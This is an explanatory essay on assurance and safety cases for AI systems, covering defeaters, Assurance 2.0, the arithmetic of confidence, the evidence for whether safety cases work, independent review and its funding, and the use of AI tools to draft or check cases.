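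In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say they know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to check software against its requirements. The problems have come from the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Reviewers seem to do well at comparing a product with a detailed specification, but less well at judging whether the specification covers the right dangers. In an AI safety case, they should probably spend most of their time on that judgment.

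### Writing down reasons for doubt

The other reply is to record "defeaters", meaning reasons why part of an argument might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- A rebutting defeater attacks a claim: "The tool misses collapsed lungs in patients with chest tubes."
- An undermining defeater attacks evidence: "The same patients appear in the training and test data."
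- An undercutting defeater attacks an inference: "Good results on two scanners do not show that the tool works on a third."

The people who wrote the assurance case then investigate each doubt. If they can refute it, the argument stands. Otherwise, they have to change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and 12 had used defeaters. One said that their team had written a safety case for every release of its product, then tried defeaters for the first time and found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. This is a single recollection, but it suggests that defeaters can reveal many problems missed in earlier safety cases.

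The method has no obvious stopping point, because a reviewer can always think of another doubt. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that are easy to investigate and likely to prove correct. For example, a doubt that has a 30% chance of being correct and takes two days to check should come before one that has a 40% chance and takes 20 days.

Authors can also raise easy doubts just to refute them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, how serious it is and what the judgement assumes. One published measure of confidence counts how many of the defeaters the authors have resolved. A team could improve its score from 8 out of 10 to 18 out of 20 by adding and resolving ten trivial defeaters, without resolving the two serious ones.

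### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have built defeaters into a stricter way of writing assurance cases, which they call Assurance 2.0. It limits authors to five kinds of step.

| Step | What the author does | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Accurate" becomes "finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with another that supports it | Uses accuracy on test X-rays to support accuracy at the hospital |
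| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Makes a separate claim for each type of scanner |
| Calculation | Derives one value from others | Works out the expected number of missed cases a year |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a report | "The tool found 470 of 500 collapsed lungs in the test" |

The main rule is that the supporting claims must guarantee the claim above them, which usually requires the author to add a side-claim. For example, "the tool works on scanner A" and "the tool works on scanner B" guarantee that it works throughout the hospital only with the side-claim that the hospital has no other scanners. A reviewer can check the side-claim by walking round the building, and staff know that buying a new scanner would invalidate the argument.

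Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a test may show that a tool found 470 of 500 collapsed lungs, but the useful claim is that it will find at least 90% at this hospital. The author of the assurance case has to justify the step between the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that AI lacks good theories for doing so. The side-claim supporting the step would be that future patients resemble those in the test, which nobody can guarantee. Stating this side-claim makes the doubt visible but does not remove it. Assurance 2.0 allows steps that fall short of a guarantee if the author marks them and examines them with extra care.

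To judge how much a piece of evidence supports a claim, the reviewer compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For example, developers might sign a statement that no test data leaked into training 99% of the time if that were true, but also 90% of the time if it were false, because most would not have noticed a leak. The statement would raise a reviewer's confidence in the claim from 50% to only 52%. A search that finds no patients shared between the training and test sets might be 95% likely without a leak and 10% likely with one, which would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 90%. These percentages are invented, but rough guesses are enough to show which evidence is worth requesting.

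Finally, the conclusion must be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change it. A reviewer can never be certain of that and can only report how hard people have searched for such information. Chen and colleagues also find that Assurance 2.0 gives too little help with measuring confidence, managing remaining doubts and handling defeaters in practice.

### The arithmetic of confidence

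Small doubts about supporting claims add up. Suppose a top claim depends on 20 supporting claims, all necessary and together sufficient, and a reviewer is 99% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Whether or not they are independent, the chance that some claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, which is 20%. The reviewer can therefore be at least 80% confident in the top claim.

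| Confidence in each of 20 claims | Overall, if doubts are independent | Lowest possible overall |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% |

Overall confidence can also be higher than the middle column shows. In the second row, it is 99% if all 20 claims would fail for the same reason, such as bad labels, and otherwise hold. Adding the doubts gives the exact total only when no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues instead give independence as the condition, but the minimum is valid either way.

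Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but reaching 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future attacks.

Many practitioners reject these calculations. Of Diemert and colleagues' 19 interviewees, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only two had used one on a real system. Some thought an unfounded number was worse than none, because managers might trust it. One wondered how to defend "86% confidence" to a regulator. The more elaborate methods also need many guesses. One method requires four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, so a case with 300 bottom-level claims and 200 higher ones would need 1,800 numbers.

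In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway tested several published methods. They had little success reproducing the worked examples, and some methods gave implausible results. They found little evidence that any of the techniques would produce trustworthy answers in practice.

The simple methods also penalise thoroughness. Adding a claim about night-time staffing, held with 99% confidence, lowers the overall confidence, even though the danger was there before anyone wrote it down. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust for this by hand, but the result then depends partly on the adjustment. They consider such numbers fairly weak evidence about a whole case, and more useful for deciding how much effort to put into each part.

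The arithmetic is most useful as a warning that a reviewer who feels pretty sure of each of 20 claims should not feel pretty sure of the conclusion.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Habli and colleagues reviewed the research and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak. The main study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published work and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports from large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Controlled studies were lacking, partly because companies keep their safety cases private and will not pay to assure the same product twice.

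The interviews by Diemert and colleagues give evidence of what people do in practice. All 19 participants used some form of review, but only five described checking each reasoning step systematically, and only six used their assessment of confidence to support a decision to deploy. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and did not measure whether any product became safer.

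Habli and colleagues outline a study that could provide better evidence. It would compare a structured safety case for aircraft software, a detailed hazard log and the usual DO-178C documents by counting safety events caused by software over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to familiar wheel-braking software but help with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, assurance cases may be more useful for AI than for conventional systems, but this is still a hypothesis.

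An experiment on reviewers' judgement would be much cheaper. Researchers could plant ten faults in a safety case, then ask half the reviewers to write defeaters and the other half to review it as usual. If the first group found 60% of the faults and the second 40%, about ten reviewers per group might be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if their skills varied widely.

### An early test of outside assurance

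In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a process for outside assessors. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to users, collects data and documents, and grades both the development process and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor can also state in the final report that they had too little access to reach a verdict, a useful option for any reviewer.

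The researchers tested the process on two systems, interviewing four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents and seven involved with a tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed that the developers of one tool had not consulted its users properly at the start and had built "something that no one was asking for". Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation and mostly considered the process sound and usable.

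This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers were testing their own process, and the document tool was already out of use. They collected no data or performance results from either system, so they tried only half of a method meant to cover both process and results. They interviewed nobody in need of housing, and neither tool was safety-critical in the way a car or an insulin pump is. Kim and colleagues call the work exploratory.

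### Who should review, and who should pay

The people who build and run a system should write its assurance case, because they can act on what they learn. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the Ministry of Defence contracted out the Nimrod case and simply accepted the result. Haddon-Cave's review therefore recommended "home-grown" cases that are also short and easy to understand, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

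Reviewers should come from outside, but they need enough technical knowledge to challenge the assurance case. For a medical AI product, this probably means at least a clinician, a machine learning engineer and a safety engineer. They also need access to the raw results and the right to talk to staff without a manager present.

Payment is harder to arrange, because a developer that chooses and pays its reviewer can hire someone more agreeable next time. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues suggest starting early to reduce the cost, and studying whether publishing the reports would make companies more accountable. Their funding came partly from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accountancy firm that could benefit from a market for AI assurance.

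It would be better if the regulator or customer chose the reviewer and the developer paid a fixed fee, whatever the verdict. Small companies might need help with the fee. If the developer has to choose the reviewer, the contract should at least let the reviewer send objections directly to whoever decides on deployment.

### Should AI tools draft or check a case?

A safety case can take years to write, but a model may change every few weeks, which makes automation attractive. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes replacing human approval of each change with an automatic check that combines safety results and blocks any release that breaks a rule. One of the paper's examples contains a mistake that such a check would repeat at every release. Two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the paper calls the lower score a "conservative" estimate for the pair voting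 together. But both models might be right on only 40% of inputs, and if the system resolved every disagreement the wrong way, the true score would be 0.4.

Language models seem better suited to suggesting doubts. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this in two case studies. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one could examine all the elements of a 500-element case much faster than a person could. It might still raise so many trivial objections that the reviewer overlooks the important one.

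Barrett and colleagues also tried estimating probabilities with language models instead of a panel of experts. They value the method because others can reproduce the results. However, several copies of the same model may agree only because they share the same mistake.

Using a language model to draft an assurance case is riskier than using one to check it. A model can write a fluent argument for a false claim, and if the same model then reviews that argument, the review isn't independent. Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work mainly by making engineers understand their system better. If so, a team that lets a model write the case could lose most of the benefit, even if the document is excellent.

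A team can test an AI checker before using it by planting faults in an assurance case, just as researchers could test human reviewers. If the checker finds 15 of 20 faults, its true detection rate could be between about 51% and 91%. Such a checker could help with a review, but a person who understands the system would still have to read the case.
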